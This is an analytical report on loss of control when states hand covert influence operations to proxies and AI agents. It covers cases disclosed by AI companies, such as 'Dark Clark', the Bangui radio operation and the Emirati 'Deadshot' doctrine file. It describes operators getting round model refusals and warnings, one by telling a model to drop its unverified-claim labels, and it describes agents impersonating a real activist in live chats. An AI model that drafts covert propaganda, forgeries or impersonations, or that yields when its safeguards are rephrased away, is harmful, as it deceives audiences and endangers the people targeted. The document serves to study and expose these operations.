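# Loss of control when states delegate influence operations to AI agents

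## What it means for a state to delegate an influence operation

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Governments have long run such operations, but they have rarely done all the work themselves. During the Cold War they gave much of the writing, printing and broadcasting to contractors, exile groups, front organisations and radio stations. In the 2020s they began giving parts of the work to AI systems as well. Delegating in either way lets a government get more done and distance itself from the operation, but it also gives up some control over the result.

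Definitions of influence operations differ mostly over secrecy. The Atlantic Council (2021) counts any activity that a state coordinates or supports and that seeks to influence an audience in that state's interests, which would include a government broadcaster working under its own name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an AI company's account of how people abused its models, defines them more narrowly, by the intent to deceive or covertly influence, typically with the origin concealed. The narrower definition is more useful for thinking about delegation, because a government that acts openly has much less need of an intermediary. Neither definition requires false content, so an accurate article still qualifies if a foreign ministry secretly paid for it and it ran under the name of an invented local journalist.

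The sponsor is the state body that orders and pays for an operation, and a proxy is a person, firm or group that carries it out. The work often passes through several proxies in turn. Anthropic described one such operation in the Central African Republic that led back to Politology, an influence branch of the Russian mercenary company Wagner. Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have controlled Politology since late 2023. Politology's coordinator in the capital, Bangui, chose topics and talking points and used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to turn them into scripts and posts. A local radio station then published the material as its own.

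Claude handled one request at a time in that chain, roughly as a sub-editor would. An AI agent, by contrast, is a language model that uses tools and memory to carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a human prompting each one. Operators steer agents largely through standing instructions, which are files of goals, rules and approved sources that the agent reads at the start of every session.

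### Why states hand the work over

Covert work gives states an additional reason to delegate, which is to avoid blame. Deniability is a sponsor's ability to disown an operation and be believed, or at least to avoid being held to account. The United States made it a formal doctrine early in the Cold War under the name "plausible denial", and commercial firms now sell it along with the content. Anthropic's investigators traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and saw signs that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. They could not establish who the customers were, and they found no evidence that any government directed the work. If a government was paying, the arrangement hid its role, but outsiders would see the same evidence if no government was involved.

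States also delegate influence operations for the same reasons any organisation outsources work. The LKM network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages from a single operator account, and few ministries employ writers in that many languages. The coordinator in Bangui also used Claude for management work, having it draft job descriptions, contracts that demanded loyalty to Russia, and a scoring system for deciding which staff to fire. Anthropic believes this sort of work would otherwise need a staffed programme office.

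Much of this market is older than language models. In a collection of essays on investigating influence operations edited by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute cites an Oxford estimate that clients had spent $60 million on private disinformation services since 2009. Wallis also describes 940 accounts that Twitter had linked to the Chinese state. Many had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment before they switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests, during Beijing working hours. Wallis's team suspected that a proxy had bought the accounts second-hand on the government's behalf. This is a hypothesis, though the abrupt change of language and subject is hard to explain otherwise.

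### Where the word "blowback" comes from

In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence organized the overthrow of Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadeq. Donald Wilber, one of the planners, wrote the CIA's internal history of the coup in March 1954, and the agency issued it as a secret document in 1969. A former official leaked it to *The New York Times* in 2000.

*Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran* (Wilber, 1969) is a good record of delegation in practice. The CIA's director approved $1 million for the Tehran station to spend in any way that would bring Mossadeq down, and the station needed no further permission so long as its chief and the ambassador agreed. The station gave its propaganda line to its own Iranian agents and to a network that British intelligence ran through a family of brothers in Tehran. In a commentary that the National Security Archive (2000) published with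 the leaked history, the political scientist Mark Gasiorowski noted the newspaper's account that CIA agents had harassed religious leaders and bombed one leader's home to turn the clergy against Mossadeq. Gasiorowski thought that Iranians in a CIA network had probably done it.

Chalmers Johnson, a scholar of Asia and former CIA consultant, traced the first use of "blowback" to this March 1954 document. In *Blowback*, an article for *The Nation*, Johnson (2001) connected the word with the CIA's fear that its interference in Iran might eventually rebound. The people using the word in that setting had run one operation and were worried about its after-effects.

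Chalmers Johnson did more than anyone to broaden the meaning of "blowback". His 2000 book, as his editor quotes it in History News Network's *Chalmers Johnson's "Blowback" for the 21st Century*, says that CIA officials coined the term for internal use and defines it as "the unintended consequences of policies that were kept secret from the American people". The term now covered a country's foreign policy rather than a single operation. The Washington Times (2000), reviewing the book, used the example of Afghanistan, where on Johnson's account American military aid after the Soviet invasion of 1979 had produced the Taliban. That example does not involve propaganda. The broader meaning keeps only the secrecy of the older one, since people who do not know what their government did will experience the consequences as an unprovoked attack.

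A meaning this broad is hard to test, because a determined historian can link almost any hostile act to some earlier secret policy. A narrower definition is harm that a covert operation causes to its sponsor or to people the sponsor did not mean to harm. One form is replay, in which people in the sponsor's own country pick up and believe propaganda that the sponsor planted abroad.

### Four kinds of lost control

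A sponsor can lose track of what is happening in an operation, and it can lose control over what its proxies or AI systems say, who finds out, and how others respond. One of these failures often leads to another, but they have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse. Close supervision, for instance, keeps a proxy on message but leaves more evidence of who is in charge.

Drift is the gap between what a sponsor wants done and what its proxy or AI agent does. In principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies people acting on others' behalf, drift is the normal result of hiring someone with separate interests and better information. LKM's interests were plainly commercial, since its network rewrote the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences. AI also gives a say over content to the model provider, the company that runs the model and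 can see, refuse and report its use. When the coordinator in Bangui wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the coordinator used anonymous sources instead.

Sponsors also depend on their proxies to report how an operation is going. In 1953 British intelligence gave the CIA a list of its Iranian contacts, who were officers, members of parliament, clerics, journalists and street gangs. The CIA's Tehran station replied that these assets were "far overstated and oversold". The British conceded that the Rashidian brothers had weaknesses but vouched for their willingness to take risks, which, by Wilber's account, they did show that August. The station had its own people in the city who could judge the assets for themselves, whereas a modern client may have only a dashboard. Anthropic caught a Turkish firm running about a thousand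 fake accounts aimed at Malaysia. The firm had built a dashboard that showed likes and views in the millions, and the same software let the user set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic could not verify the totals, and a client would have had the same trouble.

Discovery depends on attribution, which means establishing who is behind an operation. Every helper a sponsor takes on holds some of the evidence. Anthropic connected LKM's supposedly independent newsrooms because they all used shared hosting behind one deployment. In the Central African case, Anthropic began its inquiry after a tip from outside investigators who track Wagner, and their reporting independently confirmed who was involved. Social media companies usually see an operation once its posts are circulating, whereas a model provider may see it while the operators are still planning.

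Even an undiscovered operation can provoke a reaction that its sponsor did not choose. The Indian Chronicles network ran for fifteen years before researchers at EU DisinfoLab exposed it. During that time, an event it held led Pakistan's government to summon the Swiss ambassador in protest.

All four raise the question of whether anyone can stop or recall a campaign. A sponsor can dismiss a proxy or switch off an AI agent, but the material already released stays in circulation. João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos, writing in the collection by Jackson and colleagues, explains that deleting a Facebook post removes it for everyone who shared it, whereas forwarding a WhatsApp message puts a separate copy on each recipient's phone. Any recipient can upload that copy elsewhere, where it gets a new identifier. If every member of a full 256-person group forwarded a message to a different full group,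 it could reach about 65,500 people, and one more round would take it to 16.7 million. Real messages fall far short of these maximums, but the copies cannot be recalled at any scale. A public correction is also difficult, because a sponsor that disowns a false story has to explain how it knows the story is false.

The working method can also survive a shutdown. Anthropic found operators reusing the same doctrine files across hundreds of sessions, so people producing content for one campaign never had to coordinate or even know each other. One operator was preparing a course to teach others the workflow.

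### Three levels of automation

Sponsors and proxies vary widely in how much they delegate to machines. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, describes three stages. In the first, a human approves each item and scripts post it. In the second, the system can amplify a trending topic unprompted within set bounds, but people still decide on targets and tactics. In the third, the system plans and adjusts the operation by itself, dropping messages and personas that fail and refining those that work. In August 2025, Olejnik considered the first stage current and expected the second in the near term and the third in the medium term.

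The Bangui operation was near the bottom of this scale. LKM's pipeline, which generated and published articles automatically in a fixed format, was closer to the middle. Anthropic's clearest evidence for the top level comes from hacking, where groups of AI agents broke into systems and stole data for hours or days with minimal supervision. Even there, people still mostly chose the targets and reviewed the results. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of danger, since a human directed every step of several of the worst intrusions.

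Olejnik tested whether the writing still needs a person. Four small language models, running on consumer hardware, played eight political personas in 180 debates taken from a Reddit forum, and one of the four also graded all the results, including its own. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. The personas held steady, with median scores between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5 for matching their assigned style, tone and stance, but the far-left and far-right personas grew more extreme when challenged. Depending on the model, 42 to 64 per cent of their replies to an opening post were graded as extreme, compared with 69 to 85 per cent of their replies to a counter-argument, under the same persona instructions. No human checked the grading and nobody posted the replies, so the experiment shows that the models can produce replies in character without a human writer, but not whether those replies persuade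 anyone. The rise in extremity is still a risk for a sponsor that wants a measured tone and lets the system argue with strangers.

Olejnik expected covert operators to prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run out of the maker's sight. Using a model on a company's servers risks exposure, and Olejnik knew of no confirmed state actor that had run a significant operation that way. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures have made that observation out of date. Russian operators used a company's servers despite the risk, and the Bangui coordinator was exposed.

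### The Breakout Scale

Investigators need a way to compare operations while they are still uncovering them. They usually use the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo first published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020 and explains it again in the collection by Jackson and colleagues.

| Category | How far the content has spread |
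|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community |
| Two | Several platforms but no new community, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically |
| Five | A celebrity, which includes a leading politician, amplifies it |
| Six | It causes a real-world effect, such as violence or a change of policy, or poses a credible risk of one |

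An operation's rating can change quickly. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, but it stayed in Category Two because real users almost always ignored them. Then it planted leaked papers on trade talks between Britain and the United States. Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the British opposition, presented the papers to the public weeks before a general election, which moved the operation directly from Category Two to Category Five. Nimmo therefore advises rating a long campaign moment by moment.

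The Breakout Scale measures potential impact. An operation has to be seen to succeed, but reaching many people does not necessarily change anyone's mind. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compared six frameworks and found that this one gives more weight to reach than to harm, though it was also one of only two with clear instructions for measuring. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) uses a far stricter test, defining influence as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. Almost no investigator can make that comparison while a campaign is live, so the Breakout Scale is still used because nothing else is as practical.

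The scale has two limitations that matter for delegated work. It does not record whether the sponsor wanted the effect, so a Category Six rating can mean that an operation succeeded or that it backfired; Nimmo puts the summoning of the Swiss ambassador in that category. It also suits operations meant to reach a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that AI favours another kind, in which fake personas join communities and build relationships one conversation at a time. Such an operation could fully achieve its aims and still be rated at the bottom of the scale.

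## State campaigns that AI companies and social platforms have disclosed

Most public evidence about states using AI in influence operations comes from the model providers Anthropic and OpenAI, which ban users who break their rules and sometimes publish what those users were doing. In its first report on such operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI found that its services had not brought them a significantly larger audience. Michigan Public (2024) quoted Ben Nimmo, who was investigating these operations for OpenAI, as saying that AI helped operators produce more content but not put it in front of people in a believable way.

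In most of the campaigns the two companies disclosed in 2026, people still chose the targets, gave the model its tasks and arranged publication. The AI's share of the work varied far more, from editing a status report for a manager to writing the posts.

### Comments, cartoons and work reports from China

In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement had tried to use ChatGPT to plan "cyber special operations". According to the summary in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the targets included Japan's prime minister and Chinese dissidents. The methods included impersonating Americans, working with online influencers and running fake accounts on several platforms. The wider strategy favours Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally. If operators follow it, American companies will see only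 the work that operators still do with American models.

In June OpenAI disclosed two more groups of accounts that likely originated in China, one of which it called "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, so the work probably passed from an official body to a contractor and then to a chatbot. They asked ChatGPT, in Simplified Chinese, to write English comments in the voices of ordinary Americans complaining that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The operators made the editorial choices themselves, picking a power grid operator's capacity auction as the news to respond to and telling ChatGPT which causes to stress. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the comments and images beside links to genuine news stories. One of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess,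 although the campaign opposed data centres.

The same team targeted Chinese people living abroad. It asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, but ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. The team also asked for messages to a YouTuber, written as if by Chinese immigrants in the United States, that encouraged a former Chinese police officer living there to speak about American policy failures. OpenAI thought this tactic was new. If it had worked, a real person would have supplied the criticism, and the operators would not have controlled the wording.

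OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. But it learned a lot about the team's methods because the operators used ChatGPT to polish their work reports. One report described how to build credible, long-lasting Facebook accounts and hide their coordination from the platform.

OpenAI called the other group "Tech and Tariffs". Its users wrote like people in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The users asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy, in English, Chinese, Italian and Japanese. They specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping and China. One user also asked for a design for a system to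 monitor public opinion online, and ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data. The campaign stayed on X and drew almost no response, which put it in Category One of the Breakout Scale.

OpenAI connected "Tech and Tariffs" to a set of X accounts that had been falsely claiming since late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI's models generated none of those posts. It made the connection because those accounts repeatedly promoted the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and members of both sets once quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. This is reasonable evidence of a shared operator, but OpenAI was investigating an attack on itself and has an interest in how the public sees data centres, which it describes as a foundation of American technological leadership. The company acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing worries about energy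 prices, so the case is no reason to think that opposition to data centres comes from China.

### Invented experts and reporters

Fake social media accounts seldom attract an audience, and several operations have tried to reach a publisher's readers instead. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a ChatGPT user, likely based in Russia, who wrote long articles about African politics. The user mostly wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted in a manager's instructions in Russian, with edits and detailed feedback on the drafts. OpenAI named the operation "No Bell" after an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

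African news websites ran many of the articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research records, but it found his photograph on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Somebody had removed the long dashes from one article, presumably because readers associate them with AI, and a Ghanaian website published the garbled sentence that resulted. The operation's Facebook Pages did poorly, and the largest that OpenAI described had about 3,000 followers, but the articles on news sites put the operation at the low end of Category Four.

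An Iranian operation used the same approach for longer. OpenAI disclosed it in October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* and called it "Bogus Bylines". Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under their names. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles, draft pitches to editors, help with internal reports and write batches of comments in English and Persian. Roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026.

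OpenAI rated "Bogus Bylines" Category Four because outlets published its articles, but the number of people who read them is unknown. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Derek Johnson, 2026) reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI did not name the outlets, so the follower count is hard for others to check. It also did not name a sponsor, and thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire. The case for calling this a state campaign therefore depends mainly on where the operators were and what they wrote about.

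In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts, very likely run from Russia, that had been promoting the International Burke Institute. The institute presented itself as an "expert community" in Israel. It listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and had an index of national sovereignty that rated Russia favorably. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that at least three of the people listed were current or former experts at the Council, an American think tank, and that none of them had heard of the institute.

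The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that operators used ChatGPT to write replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack and posts advertising the institute's articles. One operator also used it to write German posts for a Telegram channel critical of Ukraine and the German government. Another used it to design logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked it for Russian summaries of what those channels were publishing.

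The operation's clumsiest mistakes were in the articles on the institute's website, which ChatGPT did not write. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. A piece on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, although the operators had told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian.

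Most of the institute's posts had few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and when submitting articles, but it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

### "Dark Clark" and its unwitting employees

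The other operation in OpenAI's October disclosure, "Dark Clark", was named after "Mia Clark", an invented leader through whom operators in Russia appear to have controlled a body called the Social Research Center. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. It hired researchers in Latin America who, Antoniuk reported, seem to have worked in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians. They wrote most of what the centre published.

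The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog's account of the disclosure. In most cases OpenAI did not see its models producing campaign material, though the operators did use ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and for scripts for audio recordings. Because the reports discussed wages, hiring and firing at the centre, OpenAI concluded that the Russian group was probably running it rather than observing it or working for it. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, noted that the disclosure provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

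Most of the activity aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation. Derek Johnson describes a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine, and a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. Some of the activity concerned domestic politics. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government denied this. Spreading such false news during street protests could have hurt people, whatever the operators intended.

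The operators also staged events for the press to report. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how they impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events to use against Ukraine. *„Dark Clark”. Piskorski, Braun i rosyjska prowokacja* (Disinfo Digest, 2026) traces one such story from a school in Lima to Poland. According to Peruvian newspapers, pupils at the school learned about Volodymyr Zelensky alongside the Ukrainian nationalists Stepan Bandera and Symon Petliura. In July 2026 Mateusz Piskorski wrote about the event in the Polish periodical *Myśl Polska* and accused Ukrainian diplomats of promoting a nationalist version of history. The operation was directed at Latin America, and its operators may or may not have wanted the story to be used in Poland.

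OpenAI rated "Dark Clark" Category Five, the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted. Derek Johnson links the rating to the fact-checks and official denials that the false stories provoked. These responses fit Nimmo's definition only loosely, because Category Five requires a celebrity or leading politician to amplify the content, and a government that denies a rumour is trying to stop it. A denial still carries the rumour to people who had not heard it, and it shows that officials thought the story had spread far enough to need an answer, but it is little evidence of how many people believed the story.

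OpenAI did not attribute the operation to any Russian agency. The users had asked ChatGPT about Politology, the organisation behind the Bangui operation, "far more" than about any other Russian body. This alone is weak evidence of a connection, since people look up rivals as well as employers. If the connection is real, OpenAI and Anthropic each caught a different part of the same organisation in 2026, and the two parts were using different companies' models on different continents.

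### Claude in state newsrooms and propaganda offices

Anthropic could name the institutions behind its cases more often, partly because those institutions did less to hide. The Bangui coordinator's scripts aired on Radio Lengo Songo, which Wagner created and funded in 2017, according to All Eyes on Wagner. The operators also got material onto the national broadcaster and, in exchange for the airtime, offered places on a training programme for foreign journalists run by Rossiya Segodnya, a Russian state media group. None of this needed AI, and the templates that the coordinator kept reusing suggest that most of the planning was done before anyone used Claude.

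In Bangui, Claude refused to name real people as militants but helped score the radio station's staff. When it pointed out that the scoring criteria were politically weighted, the coordinator gave them neutral labels and continued. The coordinator also produced forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the content daily and local news outlets carried it. The local outlets are the stronger reason, since Wagner founded the station and it is therefore one of the operation's own channels.

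Anthropic also removed four accounts that supplied content to Russian state media, whose users worked much as ordinary journalists do. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian articles, which appeared on the outlet's Telegram channel and on the state news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets repeated these articles, so one story seemed to have several independent sources. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik, supervised by one of its producers, and passed the same output to a Telegram channel that posed as independent. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to prepare captions and voiceover scripts for live television.

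Anthropic did not assign these newsrooms a Breakout category. The matches it found between Claude's output and published material ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that went out on air, and it could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude. RT and Sputnik already had audiences, and their staff would have filled the same slots without AI, but Claude increased how much one employee could produce. In one case involving Russian state media, Claude marked certain claims as unverified, which may have made the user hesitate briefly before telling it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

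The Iranian accounts belonged to people working within or for three bodies: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is part of the culture ministry; the provincial Islamic Propaganda Office in Mashhad, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room out of a seminary; and the Bina Cultural Observatory, which belongs to the Islamic Propaganda Organization. They used Claude to do the work of a planning department, having it write doctrine manuals, campaign plans, sets of personas, databases of targets, and ministerial documents that included arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. One user told Claude that the role of Iran's cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director".

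Anthropic also saw the operators use Claude to turn official intelligence bulletins into content in six languages, and they planned to expand to twenty. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, they attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND and Brookings. They distributed some of the content through the Mashhad office's "Manjanegh" (Catapult) network. Dozens of activists in the network repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services.

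Claude is not available in Iran, so these users reached it with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. They told it their location, employer and job, and some of their documents had their institution's branding in the footer. Anthropic rated the three operations Category Three after seeing their content on several platforms. The clearest examples came from channels on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service, that were aligned with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's ideological military force. Those channels reached Persian speakers in Iran who already followed them. There is much less evidence that the operations reached the foreign audiences in their plans.

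### What the social platforms have added

Social media companies often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the posts they remove. In October 2026, three weeks before the American midterm elections, X announced that it had suspended 13,000 accounts tied to influence operations from Iran, China and Russia. According to *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026), the networks used fake accounts to promote political content about candidates "across the political spectrum". X did not disclose how many accounts were tied to each country. Sunil does not connect the networks with AI, so the suspension shows that fake accounts remain common on X, but not that models wrote their posts.

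Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed "No Bell", an operation whose use of AI is well documented, and banned the operation's Facebook Pages. One of those Pages, "Kenya Watchtower", had previously been called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators had bought it from someone uninvolved in the campaign. Investigators needed Facebook's records to find the earlier name and ChatGPT's logs to find the manager's edits. The user also asked ChatGPT to write prompts for Google's Gemini and to alter an image that seemed to have come from Gemini, then posted the altered image as the banner of another Kenyan Page.

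### Automation and reach compared

Nearly all of these campaigns belong at or below the lowest of Olejnik's three stages, in which a person approves each item, but they differ in how much people delegated to the AI. In the table, "support" means the AI mostly did office work, and "drafting" means it wrote or rewrote content on request. "Standing instructions" means saved files or scripts kept the AI producing content with less prompting. That group contains three more of Anthropic's cases, which the company linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK and a supporter of a Bangladeshi party.

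| Campaign | Who ran it | Level of automation | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark Clark" | Operators in Russia, agency not identified | Support, with some forgeries | Five |
| Central African Republic | Politology | Drafting and staff management | Four |
| "Bogus Bylines" | Operators in Iran, possibly a hired firm | Drafting | Four |
| "No Bell" | Operator likely in Russia | Drafting | Four, low end |
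| Three Iranian institutions | State-aligned propaganda bodies | Planning and drafting | Three |
| International Burke Institute | Operators very likely in Russia | Drafting of promotional posts | Three, lower end |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Operators likely in China | Drafting | One |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Probably a contractor for Chinese provincial governments | Drafting | None given; no breakout found |
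| Russian state-media newsrooms | Staff and contractors of state outlets | Drafting | None given |
| United Arab Emirates | Government officials | Standing instructions | Three |
| Bangladesh | One person, with no proof of party direction | Standing instructions | Three |
| MEK | Staff of the group's media outlets, among others | Standing instructions | Two |

"Cyber special operations" is missing because OpenAI's summary describes an attempt to plan operations, not a campaign whose spread anyone could rate.

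More automation did not bring more reach in this group. Human employees did most of the writing for the campaign with the highest rating, and no campaign that ran on standing instructions was rated above Category Three. Twelve cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the ratings rest on different kinds of evidence, from a government's denial to a follower count. A simpler explanation for the ratings is that campaigns in Category Four and above had a radio station, willing editors or a staffed research centre to carry their material, none of which an AI model provides. Anthropic also noticed that content in its own cases reached the most real people when state broadcasters distributed it.

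### The limits of company disclosures

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases, which are not typical misuse, so the published cases are not a sound basis for estimating how common such operations are or which country runs the most. None of the state-linked cases here leads to a Western government. This is weak evidence that Western governments do not run such operations, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both American companies and OpenAI describes its task as stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". An American agency or an ally that used AI for covert propaganda might well have its own arrangements with a provider, or use a model that no provider can monitor.

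A provider also sees only what people do with its own model. Anthropic can't see what happens to an operation's content after it is posted, so it relies on other people's research to find out. Operators also move between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an operation Anthropic had exposed involved the same actor as one OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail. If either company had kept its findings private, the two operations would probably have looked like separate campaigns.

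The operators who get caught may be unusually careless, since they have to choose an American company's model despite the risk and then type something revealing into it. The Iranian users named their employers, and the "Dark Clark" operators shared their personnel discussions. A team that used an open-weight model, or that asked ChatGPT only for unsuspicious help such as translation, would be much less likely to appear in these reports. The disclosures therefore show what some operators do, but they are weaker evidence of what the most capable ones do.

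The companies' attributions vary widely in strength. Anthropic expresses high confidence that the newsroom users' work went to Russian state media, and it ties each Iranian account to a named institution. OpenAI usually names only a country and qualifies the claim with "likely" or "very likely". Part of the evidence is the language of the prompts, which a careful impostor could imitate. Outsiders can examine the websites, posts and broadcasts, but they cannot verify the companies' accounts of what users typed.

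Some cases have independent support, such as that from All Eyes on Wagner for the Bangui operation. Anyone could compare the Burke Institute's articles with the originals. The Bolivian government's denial shows that the recording about the water supply circulated, but not who made it. Many news stories about "Dark Clark" appeared within days of OpenAI's announcement, but they mostly repeat the company's findings.

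## Campaigns in which AI agents work from standing instructions

A language model starts each session with no record of the last one unless somebody supplies it, so operators who use a chatbot have to explain what they want every time. The team behind "Data Center Bandwagon" did this when it ordered comments about electricity bills. Operators can instead write standing instructions once and have software load them into every session.

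A campaign built this way can run as a loop. The model reads the files and its memory, which consists of notes saved from earlier sessions. It generates posts, articles or replies, and a person or a script publishes them. In the most advanced version, data on how readers responded is added to the memory and changes what the model produces next. Olejnik also includes a set of rules for choosing the next action, which can be as simple as a posting timetable or can adjust automatically to readers' reactions.

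A person always has to set a campaign's goal, but can delegate to AI agents the decisions about which events to respond to, whom to target, whether an item is fit to publish and what to change when a message fails. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed three campaigns whose operators delegated different decisions. Only one, run for officials of the United Arab Emirates, is tied to a state. The others belong to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK and to one person in rural Bangladesh, and are relevant here because a state could copy their methods.

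### The Emirati doctrine file

A single operator ran the Emirati campaign, using a Claude persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. In each of hundreds of sessions, a master doctrine file instructed the persona to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally" through a coordinated campaign in the region and on both sides of the Atlantic. The Brotherhood is an Islamist movement with branches in many countries. Anthropic linked the operator to Emirati government officials with high confidence, and the doctrine file named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work.

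The operator funded and ran a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts. At the same time, the operator ran a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human-rights reports written by the state. The operator also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on journalists, and on United Nations investigators who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan.

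In the most ambitious part, the operator borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human-rights organisation and used Claude to write testimony for two named people to give to the UN Human Rights Council, with a rule that neither speech could mention the Emirates. Anthropic is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. In its list of general trends, it describes ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the council, but in its account of this case, it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience. The case account is more detailed, so the delivery is best treated as unproven.

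The doctrine file kept one operator's output consistent over hundreds of sessions, a job that would otherwise need a supervisor. The operator still brought current topics to Claude, which turned them into intelligence briefs, reports, speeches and lists of targets. Nothing Anthropic published shows Claude running the 300 accounts or deciding what the campaign should do next.

That consistency risked exposing the network as coordinated. The operator's internal reports called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset", yet on 4 June 2026 its accounts posted near-identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists. Matching posts are the most common sign of coordination that investigators look for.

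### An exile group's shared agent

Anthropic linked the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) to a network whose members shared a Claude-based agent called "Viktor". At least four of them worked for official media outlets of the MEK's political front. They had no visible contact with one another on Claude, but they all worked from the same playbook.

Each workspace on the shared platform had its own long-term memory files. Over time, users added lists of banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One user loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into memory as "strategic base data" for others to reuse. These files let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session.

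The agent had taken over much of the writing, but people still decided what to publish. A committee approved material, and content correctors passed it to managers in a formal review. Anthropic thinks the MEK's leadership probably assigned the work centrally, though it could not verify how much control the leadership had.

The network's conversations were probably harder for a committee to supervise. An operator had the agent read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it in Persian that it was now that person, and used it to hold live political discussions with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people at once. A live chat leaves little time for the review an editor can give an article before it runs,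 so the agent probably had the most freedom in these conversations.

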